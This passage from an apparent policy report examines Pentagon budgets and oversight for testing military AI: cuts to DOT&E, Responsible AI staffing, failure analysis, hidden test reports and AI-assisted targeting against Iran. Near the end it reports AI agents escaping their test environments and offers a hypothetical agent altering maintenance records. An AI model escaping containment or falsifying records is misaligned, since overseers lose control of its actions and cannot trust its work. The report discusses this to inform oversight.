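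The $224 million saved by the cut is also far too little to have paid for DAWG. It equals about 0.4% of DAWG's requested increase, and would cover less than a quarter of DAWG's funding even if DAWG got only its discretionary $1.0 billion. This counts against the simplest version of crowding out, in which an agency takes money from testers because it can't otherwise afford weapons. The rivalry may still have led officials to value the testers less.

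The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said the department asked for mandatory money because it suited one-time increases and gave more freedom over when to commit the funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that splitting the request between mandatory money and yearly appropriations left the budget process "disjointed" and put core priorities into one-time money. It added that the Pentagon had obligated (committed, usually by signing a contract) only half of the 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress provided them.

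That slow pace also affects the main calculation, because the 2026 total of $210.4 billion includes $65.5 billion of planned reconciliation spending, and some of the work it funds will happen later. Comparing only discretionary sums avoids this problem.

A new reconciliation bill is unlikely to pass. In June, *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators doubted it would. Defense Daily quoted Senator Mitch McConnell, a senior Republican on the committee, as saying it was "safe to conclude there will not be a third reconciliation bill". *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the money to start Hegseth's planned command for autonomous warfare was supposed to come from the same bill. Such a command has support in Congress, where the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in June to let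 the Pentagon create one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

### What Congress has approved so far

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a full-year defence appropriation for 2027, so it had approved neither the cut to DOT&E nor the increase for DAWG. Committees had proposed only small changes to the research total. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reported that House appropriators wanted to add $2.2 billion (about 1%) to discretionary RDT&E, and the Senate Armed Services Committee $1.1 billion (about 0.5%). These totals don't show whether the committees kept the cut to DOT&E, because about a tenth of the proposed House increase would be enough to reverse it.

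Senate appropriators went further in November, moving nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the regular budget, according to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill. The summary lists $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome. If both sums are part of the $69 billion, about $19 billion is left for everything else the administration wanted from reconciliation, which is about a third of what it wanted for DAWG alone. However, the committee could also have added money of its own.

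The Pentagon is operating under a stopgap law, which generally lets an agency keep spending at the previous year's rate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal dated December 8, would extend the stopgap from December 11 to March 19, 2027. At the 2026 rate, DOT&E would receive about $157 million between October 1 and March 19, which is more than the President requested for the whole year. Its managers may hold money back if they expect the final law to provide much less.

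In principle, DAWG is worse off under a stopgap law because, as the Senate Appropriations Committee pointed out, such laws don't extend programmes funded through reconciliation. But DAWG may still have unspent money from the 2025 law. Golden Dome does, and its deputy director said it was still making progress with that money, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

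When Congress does pass a full-year law, the relevant figure is under "Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense". That figure can still change, because the Pentagon may move money between programmes during the year. Senate Appropriations Committee guidance for fiscal 2026 set the threshold for such transfers at $15 million, and larger ones normally need the committees' approval. In June 2026, the White House wanted to move $1.5 billion to a radar aircraft, the E-7 Wedgetail. Novelly (2026) reports in *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail* that House members accepted a transfer of classified Air Force funds but stopped one from the Navy. The Pentagon must regularly report its transfers to Congress, so a reader can compare what Congress voted with what a programme received.

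### Where the rest of the testing money is

Weapons programmes pay for most of their own trials, so DOT&E's account is only a small part of what the Pentagon spends on testing. The services' test teams also have their own budget lines. HigherGov's *Support of Operational Testing* describes an Army line that funds the service's Operational Test Command, and its *Initial Operational Test & Evaluation* describes the Air Force's equivalent. The Missile Defense Agency's line for missile defence tests is more than nine times DOT&E's whole request.

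| Line in the R-1 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E's account | $336 million | $112 million | −67% |
| Test & Evaluation Science & Technology | $1,674 million | $3,834 million | +129% |
| Central Test and Evaluation Investment Development | $808 million | $1,154 million | +43% |
| Joint Mission Environment Test Capability | $440 million | $235 million | −47% |
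| Development Test and Evaluation | $37 million | $35 million | −5% |
| Army Test Ranges and Facilities | $437 million | $470 million | +8% |
| Army Support of Operational Testing | $64 million | $61 million | −5% |
| Ballistic Missile Defense Test | $989 million | $1,065 million | +8% |

The table gives a very different impression from the main calculation. Its first five rows are central accounts that serve many programmes. Together they rise by 63%, from $3.29 billion to $5.37 billion. RDT&E as a whole grows at almost exactly the same rate, so their combined share of it stays at about 1.6%. If only discretionary money is counted, the share rises from 1.6% to 2.5%.

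Central spending on testing is therefore keeping pace with the large requested increase in development spending, even as DOT&E loses two-thirds of its money. This is the strongest budget evidence against the general claim that the Pentagon is underfunding testing to pay for weapons. It is compatible with the narrower claim that the Pentagon is spending more on test equipment and less on independent oversight.

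Nearly all the growth comes from one budget line, Test & Evaluation Science & Technology, which had only $305 million in 2025. According to HigherGov's *Test & Evaluation Science & Technology*, it develops test technologies that can keep up with rapidly changing weapons. These could include better simulators for drone swarms and sensors for hypersonic missiles. The line's title doesn't indicate how much of the money is for AI. A 1% share of the 2027 request would be $38 million, and a 10% share would be $383 million, more than DOT&E's entire account in 2026.

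The money also buys something different from what DOT&E provides. Better instruments can help engineers discover that a drone mistakes farm lorries for missile launchers. But someone still has to decide whether the fault is serious enough to report to Congress, and DOT&E has that duty for major weapons.

Total funding for the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability falls only because the line received a one-time $250 million from the 2025 reconciliation law. Its discretionary funding rises from $190 million to $235 million.

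### Why a rise in management support is not a rise in testing

Budget activity 6, management support, includes many test ranges, so it could serve as a rough measure of testing. It rises 14%, from $12.0 billion to $13.6 billion, which would suggest a substantial increase in money for ranges and trials.

The increase comes from two other lines. A line for experiments with joint command and control, the network meant to connect sensors and weapons across the services, grows by $1.54 billion. A new Economic Defense Unit, which deals with economic threats and investment, gets $266 million. Without them, management support would fall by about 1%. Part of the command and control money may well pay for tests, but the line doesn't fund a test range or a testing office.

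The RDT&E total includes money for the industrial base, which pays to strengthen military supply chains and rises from $11.3 billion to $41.8 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $24.3 billion of this to critical minerals such as rare earths. Expanding the supply of minerals doesn't produce weapons that DOT&E would have to test that year, so including it makes the office's share look smaller than it should. With the whole industrial base line removed from both years, DOT&E's share falls from 0.169% to 0.037%, instead of from 0.160% to 0.033%, so the conclusion holds.

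Other organisations also define the total differently. AIP's budget tracker, *FY2027 Department of Defense* (2026), includes health research and the destruction of chemical weapons. Adding these items, which the R-1 lists separately, barely changes the shares. But taking the 2026 total from one source and the 2027 total from another would still introduce an avoidable error.

### Lines that move, vanish or say little

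The Army had three budget lines for research on artificial intelligence and machine learning in 2026, totalling $68.2 million. The 2027 request includes no money for any of them. Some of the work may have moved to other programmes or to the four new command and control lines in the request, which total $905 million. The R-1 doesn't show where work goes when its line loses funding.

The budget for the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, is even more misleading. Its main named line shrank from $330.3 million in 2025 to $14.1 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $11.2 million. Much of the work probably continues under other titles, but anyone who followed only that line would think the Pentagon had almost closed the office just as Hegseth was ordering an "AI-first" force. A neighbouring line, Alpha-1 Development Activities, rises from $48.5 million in 2025 to a requested $1.47 billion in 2027,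 but a keyword search would miss it because its title doesn't mention AI.

Cuts to early research may matter more in the long run. Pentagon funding for basic and applied research falls by about a fifth, from $10.3 billion to $8.2 billion. Methods for detecting whether an AI system is pursuing the wrong goal are still immature, and new ones are likely to come from this kind of research. However, the R-1 can't show whether any such project lost funding.

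Spending on classified programmes is even less visible. It rises from $37.2 billion to $58.7 billion, about 17% of the 2027 request, and could fund autonomous weapons, tests of them, or both. If the Pentagon spent 0.2% of that money on independent AI testing, the amount would exceed DOT&E's whole request. Readers can't check whether it does, and classified spending may not follow the same pattern as public spending.

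Reconciliation money is public but hard to trace. The Congressional Research Service explained that some provisions of the 2025 law didn't specify whether the money was for research, construction or buying weapons. Congress also didn't publish the usual statement connecting each provision to a budget line. The Pentagon's spending plan fills that gap, but it records the Pentagon's choices more than Congress's.

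### The cost of the war with Iran

The war with Iran competes for some of the same money. In June 2026, the White House budget office asked Congress for extra funds for the war and other priorities. The Congressional Research Service cites a press report that put the request at $67 billion. Pentagon officials had warned that it might include weapons also in the 2027 budget request, so adding the two together may count some missiles twice.

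Until Congress provides extra money, the Pentagon normally has to pay for a war from existing funds, especially those for fuel, repairs and training. Field trials use some of the same resources. A drone trial may require an infantry company, several weeks on a range and helicopters to play the enemy, and a commander who is short of fuel or crews has reason to postpone it. The war could therefore reduce testing without a cut to any testing account.

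The R-1 leaves out operating funds, so it can't show whether that has happened. Better evidence would be a test report that lists an unavailable unit or aircraft as the reason for a delay. Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink in May 2025, before the 2026 operations whose costs the White House wants Congress to cover, so the war doesn't explain that order. The war may still have made his later decisions about money harder. Senate appropriators concluded from those operations that US munitions stocks were too small, and Congress can't spend the money for extra missiles on anything else.

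### How to look for AI assurance in the budget

The R-1 has no obvious line for AI assurance. In a search of line titles for the main offices, AI and testing appear under separate headings or not at all.

| Office | Titles that mention AI | Titles that mention testing |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO | One, falling from $14.1 million to $11.2 million | None |
| DARPA | None, in a request of $5.0 billion | None |
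| Army | Three, falling from $68.2 million to nothing | Several, mostly for ranges, targets and instruments |
| Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges | None | Three, rising from $2.92 billion to $5.22 billion |
| DOT&E | None | The whole account |

No title in this table refers to TEVV, AI assurance or failure analysis, but the offices may still spend money on them. DARPA uses titles as broad as "Advanced Complex Systems", which could cover such work.

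Keyword searches also produce false matches. A search for "assured" returns secure microchips and satellite navigation. The title of CDAO's remaining line, "Dem/Val Activities", abbreviates "demonstration and validation", an older budget term for building and trying out prototypes. A reader could easily count that line as AI testing when it may pay mainly for new AI tools.

The next step is to read the justification books, in which the Pentagon describes the work behind each line. The Defense-Wide set has separate volumes for different agencies, starting with DARPA's and ending with the fifth, the Department of War's *The Joint Staff Defense-Wide Justification Book* (2026). The letters at the end of a programme element's code show which volume covers it. CDAO and the Test Resource Management Center are part of the Secretary's office, so their lines end in D8Z and belong in that office's volume.

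Within each book, the reader can search for "TEVV", "assurance", "robustness", "red team" and "failure", then sort the matches by how closely money is tied to the work. The most useful matches are projects that only test or assure AI and have their own budget figure. Others combine development and testing. Suppose the Air Force asked for $40 million to "develop, test and field" an agent that schedules aircraft repairs. Recording all $40 million as assurance would include the cost of developing and fielding the agent, so the sum should go in a separate column as an upper limit on testing. Matches that only use a word such as "robust" in a general description should be recorded as zero.

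The measurement should cover at least two years, using the same words and rules for each. A single year's total is weak evidence of whether the rivalry with China is displacing safety work, since nobody knows what the right amount would be. The change between years is better evidence, especially when compared with the change in spending on AI systems, provided that the reader tracks projects that have moved to a new budget line.

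Even a perfect count of spending would miss some testing. Companies test their models at their own expense, and soldiers who spend a week trying out a system don't appear in a research budget. The count also wouldn't measure what the testing achieved, because a well-funded trial may be badly designed and a cheap one may find a fatal fault. Congress could at least make the spending easier to track by requiring a separate programme element for testing and assuring AI. Live-fire testing has had one for years, which is why outsiders could spot its 90% cut as soon as the Pentagon published the list.

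## How to check who oversees testing and whether failures are studied

Even when Congress funds a trial, someone outside the programme has to judge whether it was realistic and what its failures mean. DOT&E does this for the largest US weapons programmes. For most other military AI, the nearest equivalent is a small Responsible AI division inside CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. An outsider can check on both by comparing their number of posts with their workload and by tracking what happens after someone finds a failure.

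### The May 2025 order to shrink DOT&E

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he wrote that the office did "redundant, nonessential" work and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He left it with 30 civilians, 15 uniformed staff and one senior executive.

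The office cost roughly $377 million to run, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, and Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, or about four-fifths of that. Salaries could account for only a small part of the saving, since a hundred civil servants would cost $25 million even at $250,000 each. Most of it had to come from outside contracts, and Hegseth ended all contractor support within seven days.

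The contractors, who numbered between 100 and 200 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, did much of the technical work. Many worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research centre that also manages the Pentagon's raw test data. CBS News reported that IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, told staff that the Pentagon had terminated all of IDA's tasks for DOT&E and that the institute could not keep its current staffing. After a 60-day "acclimation period", DOT&E's director could ask the Deputy Secretary for more money.

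It is unclear what analysis lay behind the $300 million figure. In August 2026, two Democrats on the armed services committees, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, asked Hegseth who had produced it. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), also cites a Pentagon admission that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the review behind the cuts. A general drive to shrink the government is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the cuts to the race with China.

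Congress gave DOT&E 60 days to report how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not submitted the report by May 2026, according to Military Times. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress also told the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director to fulfil the office's legal duties, but the administration's next request proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

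### Duplication or a second opinion

The Pentagon argued that the order removed redundancy, returned DOT&E to the oversight role Congress had intended, and gave the armed services "greater trust". This argument has some merit, since the services already run most trials. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was useful but burdensome, that its scope had grown over the years, and that scaling it back "might make some sense". GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

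William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, thought the services' own testers were no substitute for DOT&E. He told the magazine that an Air Force test centre might find a fault but lack the clout to get it fixed, whereas Congress and the press would notice a fault in DOT&E's annual report. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, said, "No testers, no failures." He speculated that the real aim was to field systems such as the Golden Dome missile shield very quickly.

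The cuts drew objections from a former Trump official and a Republican senator as well as from Democrats and former Biden officials. Robert Behler, who led DOT&E in Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law required. The annual report for 2024 alone was 498 pages long. According to CBS News, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told reporters the cuts would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy".

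Both sides can be right about different kinds of duplication. If DOT&E and an Air Force test centre fill in the same form, one of the forms is a waste. But if both watch a drone mistake a farm lorry for a missile launcher, the Air Force team may call it a minor fault because the programme is already late. DOT&E exists to provide a second judgement from staff who have no delivery date to protect.

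Hegseth told an audience at the National War College in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times. Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon buys something that fails or costs too much, and operational risk is the chance that troops fight without what they need. The two are harder to separate than he suggested, because if the Pentagon buys a drone with an undiscovered fault, the troops who rely on it bear the operational risk.

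### Which posts came back

The Pentagon restored some of the lost posts within months. The table shows GAO's figures for authorised civilian posts.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 | January as a share of May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 | 41% |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 | 43% |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 | 53% |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 | 64% |
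| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 | 26% |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 | 90% |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 | 51% |

Published accounts of the cut start from different totals. Military Times gives 126 authorised civilian posts before the order and CBS News gives 118, while Air & Space Forces Magazine counts about 94 civilian and uniformed staff. The fall to 30 civilians is therefore 66%, 75% or 76%, depending on the starting figure, while the magazine's count of all staff fell 51%, from about 94 to 46. The higher totals may include vacant posts. Comparisons between years are more reliable when both figures come from the same source.

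Cyber testing staff recovered best, and space did better than most areas. AI is not listed separately, so changes in its staffing are harder to track. Military Times reported that DOT&E abolished the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The staff who oversee a tank-hunting drone would probably now come from the air or land teams, which regained the fewest posts among the warfare areas.

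The office acknowledged a shortage of relevant skills. Carroll Quade, then its acting director, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analysis. He planned to study how recent cuts to the Pentagon's testing workforce had affected its expertise in emerging technology. That study would have been more useful before the cuts. The office still completed a report for the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

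The remaining staff also have less standing. The reorganisation removed the senior executives who had served as deputy directors and ranked roughly equal to two-star generals. Lower-ranking officials took over their duties on top of running their own programmes. A general whose missile has failed a trial will probably find them easier to ignore. The current director told GAO he was trying to make the deputies supervisors again, but at the lower grade.

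### Why the oversight list became shorter

DOT&E keeps a list of the programmes it oversees. The list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then shrank by 35% in one year, from 265 to 173.

Some of the reasons for this were harmless. GAO found that DOT&E had removed programmes because testing was complete, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, or because the office had decided they no longer needed oversight. DOT&E also combined some entries to match how it was already working. Listing two versions of a missile as one programme, for example, shortens the list without reducing oversight of the missile. The programmes that DOT&E chose to drop are more worrying, because a shortage of staff could have influenced that choice.

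The office's published criteria leave room for such influence. A programme belongs on the list if it is expensive enough, if Congress or the Pentagon takes a strong interest in it, or if it provides a critical capability or a significant change to a weapon. Cost is easy to check, but whether a capability is critical or a change is significant is a matter of opinion.

A chemical detector called AVCAD shows how a removal can be reasonable and still leave a gap. DOT&E dropped it in July 2025 because its development had stabilised and no major upgrades remained. But the programme had not finished retesting the detector after changing its software to reduce false alarms and adding a part to stop it overheating. A decision on full production was due in March 2026. This may be an acceptable risk for a small programme with a stable design, but it would be a poor precedent for an AI system, which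 can behave differently after every update.

Shortening the list did not reduce the workload enough to match the smaller staff. Before the order there were about three listed programmes for each civilian post (265 for 89), and afterwards there were nearly four (173 for 45). The workload per person rose by more than these figures show, because the office had also relied on contractors. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They lacked specialists in electronic warfare, for example. The end of the IDA contract also cut off their access to test data for about two months, and they lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work.

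GAO concluded that these losses made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. Without a record that a drone fails in fog, for example, a commander would not know to ground it on foggy days. However, GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed.

### What the testers found in fiscal 2025

Readers can check whether standards have already fallen by looking at DOT&E's results. In fiscal 2025, the office found the tests adequate for 16 of the 26 systems whose testing it judged, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four, similar to its record over the previous nine years.

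Its verdicts on the weapons were mostly harsher than before:

| Quality judged | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective: it can do its missions | 4 of 11 (36%) | 53% |
| Suitable: troops can rely on it and keep it working | 3 of 13 (23%) | 48% |
| Survivable: it can withstand attack | 6 of 12 (50%) | 30% |

These figures are weak evidence against the idea that the weakened office immediately began to approve everything. The samples are tiny, and Hegseth gave his order about two-thirds of the way through the fiscal year, so much of the testing came before the cuts.

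The number of reports in which the office could not reach a verdict is a more useful figure to follow. In 10 of its 28 reports on individual systems, the office could not judge at least one of the three qualities because early testing and fielding had produced too little data. That share should rise if the Pentagon fields weapons faster and tests them less.

Quade also wanted to merge much of the testing that contractors, development engineers and operational testers now do separately. Testers would then see a system earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix. But a tester who has spent two years helping design a drone's trials may find it harder to report that the drone doesn't work. Readers of future reports should therefore check who collected the data as well as who wrote the conclusions.

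### The Responsible AI division

GAO's October 2026 audit covers the much larger group of AI systems that DOT&E does not usually oversee. CDAO officials told the auditors that the Responsible AI division was supposed to assess, test and monitor systems and reduce policy barriers.

A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the division, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were still unfinished.

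The Pentagon also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where its different parts are supposed to share problems and solutions. The Navy could use it, for example, to warn the Army that an image classifier fails in snow. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny reported that during the gap, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work on the 2022 plan, and Air Force officials struggled to learn what other organisations were doing.

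The gap in the council's meetings began before Hegseth took office. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risk, EconoTimes reported. The risk effort is also safety work, and the gap therefore does not clearly show that speed displaced safety. The council has since resumed its meetings, but it still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet.

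GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email, but GAO still lists the recommendations as open and has set no date for completing them. Agreeing is easy, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had not carried out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, so GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering it to. The charter will be a better test of the Pentagon's priorities than staffing, because hiring AI specialists is slow and expensive, while a few officials could write a charter in a week. If the council still has no charter a year from now, a lack of money won't convincingly explain the delay.

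### What GAO's survey of ten AI uses can show

GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. They were the five armed services within the department, two intelligence agencies, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

EconoTimes reported that nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. But only six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks from the system. Seven expected continuous monitoring of its outputs.

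In its written answer, the Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force complained in its own answer that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. More staff in the central division might solve the first problem, but solving the second depends on what purchasing officials put into contracts.

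GAO warned that the results do not apply to the whole department. The ten uses are under 3% of the 378 the Pentagon counted, and CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher. Four of the ten respondents said no requirement for their project matched the Responsible AI principles. GAO did not pick the ten at random, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

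Respondents answered between June 12 and August 14, 2025, during the council's long gap and about five months before Hegseth's AI strategy, so the survey can't show how the strategy affected oversight. It would be a good baseline if GAO asked the same ten organisations the same questions again.

### Four questions about failure analysis

Finding a fault is only useful if someone finds out why it happened and tells the people who could repeat it. Four questions test whether an organisation does this:

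1. Does anyone have a duty to report the failure?
2. Does the report go into a database that other programmes can search?
3. Does someone independent of the programme investigate?
4. Can outsiders read the result?

US civil aviation meets all four conditions. Operators must report accidents, an independent board investigates them, and the board publishes its findings in a searchable database. A military can't publish everything, but it can meet the first three conditions in secret. Which conditions the Pentagon meets depends on the type of system.

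| Question | Large weapons programmes | Most other military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | DOT&E must report test results to the Secretary and Congress | No general published duty |
| Shared database | A contractor manages the test data | Only a proposal in the Senate |
| Independent investigator | DOT&E, while the programme stays on its list | Usually none, since CDAO leads both adoption and assurance |
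| Public result | Annual reports, until July 2026 | Occasional audits such as GAO's |

Officials often skip steps that nobody requires. In a separate review of how federal agencies buy AI, Pentagon officials told GAO they were not prepared to collect lessons learned because their policies didn't require it. Such lessons could include which contract terms had given testers the access they needed. A branch of CDAO does plan to share lessons from Responsible AI tools and best practices, which would spread good ideas but could easily leave out projects that went badly.

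Suppose a sergeant in the fighter squadron notices that some aircraft won't start even though the repair agent lists them as ready. The squadron can tell the programme office, which can ask the supplier for a fix. But the squadron has no general published duty to report the failure beyond that office, and another squadron using a similar agent may never hear of it. If the supplier concludes that mechanics were entering data wrongly, nobody independent has to check that conclusion.

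Of these gaps, the lack of a database would cost the least to fix. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should have its own store of test data, which would prevent another two-month loss of access when a contract ends. The repository in the Senate committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would also cover unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they happen more often than disasters and don't kill anyone.

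### The end of public test reports

For 25 years, anyone could read DOT&E's annual reports online. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to them, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog. Amy Henninger, the office's director, ordered the removal, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. Readers now officially need a Pentagon access card, which requires an FBI background check.

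The Pentagon justified restricting information about failures in American weapons by arguing that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* This is the clearest case in the public record of officials citing rival-state AI as a reason for such restrictions.

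The worry is reasonable in principle. A model can connect thousands of details scattered across different pages, such as a radar's poor performance in heavy rain and the late delivery of its spare parts, far faster than a team of analysts could. But rivals have almost certainly already downloaded the old reports, so removing them now does little to protect the systems they describe. The removal was also incomplete, since the files were still available at their old addresses on August 17, and POGO has since published its own copies.

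Restricting access to future reports would matter much more. A defence official did not tell Responsible Statecraft whether later editions would also be available only to cardholders. US law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version with no limits on distribution, and another law requires the Pentagon to make reports like this one public. POGO therefore thinks the removal appears to break the law. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth when the reports would return.

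Members of Congress can still get the reports, so the loss directly affects journalists, outside researchers and voters. It could also weaken Congress's oversight indirectly. LaPlante's argument for DOT&E depended on the press reporting its findings, and a committee has less reason to question the Air Force about a fault that no newspaper has mentioned. The oversight lists also became harder to find, so outsiders may not notice if the number of programmes falls below 173.

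Critics linked the removal to the administration's spending plans. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, found it "suspicious" that officials had gutted the testing office before asking for a very large budget increase, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The timing is consistent with his suspicion but does not prove it. The Pentagon had already tried to restrict the reports under Biden by marking them as controlled information, but gave up after public criticism. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already lost most of their force.

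The Pentagon could have addressed the danger more narrowly by delaying publication for a year, removing exact figures, or publishing only the verdict on each system and whether the programme had fixed its main faults. Any of these would give a rival less useful information while still letting the public see whether weapons work.

### AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran

The 2026 campaign against Iran shows how hard it is to study a failure without such records. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command, using Claude inside the Maven system, generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If 50 officers had shared the checking around the clock, each would have had 72 minutes per target. With five officers, each would have had about seven minutes. The figure measures the system's speed, but not how many officers checked the list, how many targets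 they rejected or how many were wrong.

A strike that hits the wrong building in such a campaign is a documented failure, but it takes more evidence to show that AI caused it. If a missile destroys a clinic that moved into a former barracks two years earlier, for example, at least four faults could have caused the mistake.

| Possible fault | Record that would reveal it | Would it be an AI failure? |
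|---|---|---|
| An old database still listed a barracks | The date of the last update | Not by itself |
| Image software missed signs of a clinic | The images and the software's output | Yes |
| The language model ranked a doubtful target too highly | The model's inputs, answer and stated confidence | Yes |
| An officer approved the target without checking it | The time spent and the evidence viewed | Partly, if the system encouraged too much trust |

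Errors in Maven are harder to trace because it contains more than one kind of AI. GAO says it automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video, and the language model worked on top of that image software. An investigator who saved only the language model's answer could blame the model for an error in the image software.

These faults can occur together. The old database might have supplied the wrong label, the model might have turned it into a confident recommendation, and a tired officer might have accepted it. Calling this "human error" would miss two of the three causes. An investigator could check the model's part by rerunning the case with the correct label. If the model then dropped the clinic from its list, the old data was the main problem. If it still recommended the strike, the model was also at fault.

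Until investigators publish records of this kind, critics can't show that AI caused a particular wrong strike just because Central Command used AI that day, nor can the Pentagon show that AI was harmless just because an officer gave the final approval. The Senate committee's proposal that autonomous weapons record the reasons for each choice of target might not help, because officers choosing from a ranked list are not using an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

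### When an AI agent leaves its test environment

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that during testing, some of their agents had left the environments meant to contain them. This is a security problem because the agent may reach other people's computers, and a hostile user might exploit the same weakness. It is also a safety problem because the agent did something its developers did not intend, possibly in pursuit of a goal they had given it.

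An official's questions to the company show which problem the official has in mind. Questions about which computers the agent reached and whether the company has closed the gap treat the event as a security breach, while questions about what the agent was trying to achieve, whether its training had rewarded similar behaviour and whether earlier versions did the same treat it as possible misalignment. A good response needs both kinds. If the repair agent left its test environment to alter maintenance records elsewhere, a better barrier would keep it in but would not correct its tendency to alter records instead of repairing aircraft.

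The White House's published orders deal more firmly with security than with reliability and control. NSPM-11 sets a deadline and names officials for the strategy on AI risk and assurance, which is mainly about computer security, but does neither for the research on reliability and control. Trump's definition of "AI incident response" would also cover an agent that leaves its test environment, but he assigned that job to nobody in the public text.

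Biden ordered procedures for sharing information about safety risks in contractors' AI, but Trump repealed the order. Under such procedures, a company whose agent had left a test environment could have alerted every agency using the same model. The interagency committee writing the new policy on AI in national security systems could restore the procedures, since Trump said the policy must include reporting requirements.

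## How Britain, NATO and China rank the same dangers

Other governments also have to decide how much to fear a rival's AI and how much to fear their own. We can read their documents as we read the American ones, asking which dangers officials name, which tests they must run, who can waive those tests, and how much money and staff the work gets. Britain publishes enough to answer most of these questions. NATO writes principles for 32 countries that mostly test their own weapons, and China publishes far more about the dangers of civilian AI than about its army's testing.

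### Britain's review of its armed forces

In June 2025, the British government accepted all 62 recommendations of the Strategic Defence Review, an outside study of the armed forces' needs. BBC News' *Defence plan will ensure UK is ready for war, minister says* reported that John Healey, then Defence Secretary, spoke of threats from nuclear powers like Russia and China and wanted the army to become "10 times more lethal". According to the House of Lords Library, AI is part of the planned "integrated force", which would combine troops, autonomous systems, data and digital networks.

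The review called Russia an immediate and pressing threat and China a sophisticated and persistent challenge. It strongly emphasises threats from rival states, but Britain's most urgent worry is a war in Europe, while American strategies put more weight on a race for technical leadership. This difference may affect AI testing, since an army that expects Russian jamming has more use for long field trials than one that mainly wants the newest model first.

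The government also promised to double investment in autonomous systems within the current Parliament, according to *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* (2025). The Ministry of Defence doesn't appear to publish a matching figure for testing them, so outsiders can't repeat the R-1 calculation for Britain.

### What the British rules require

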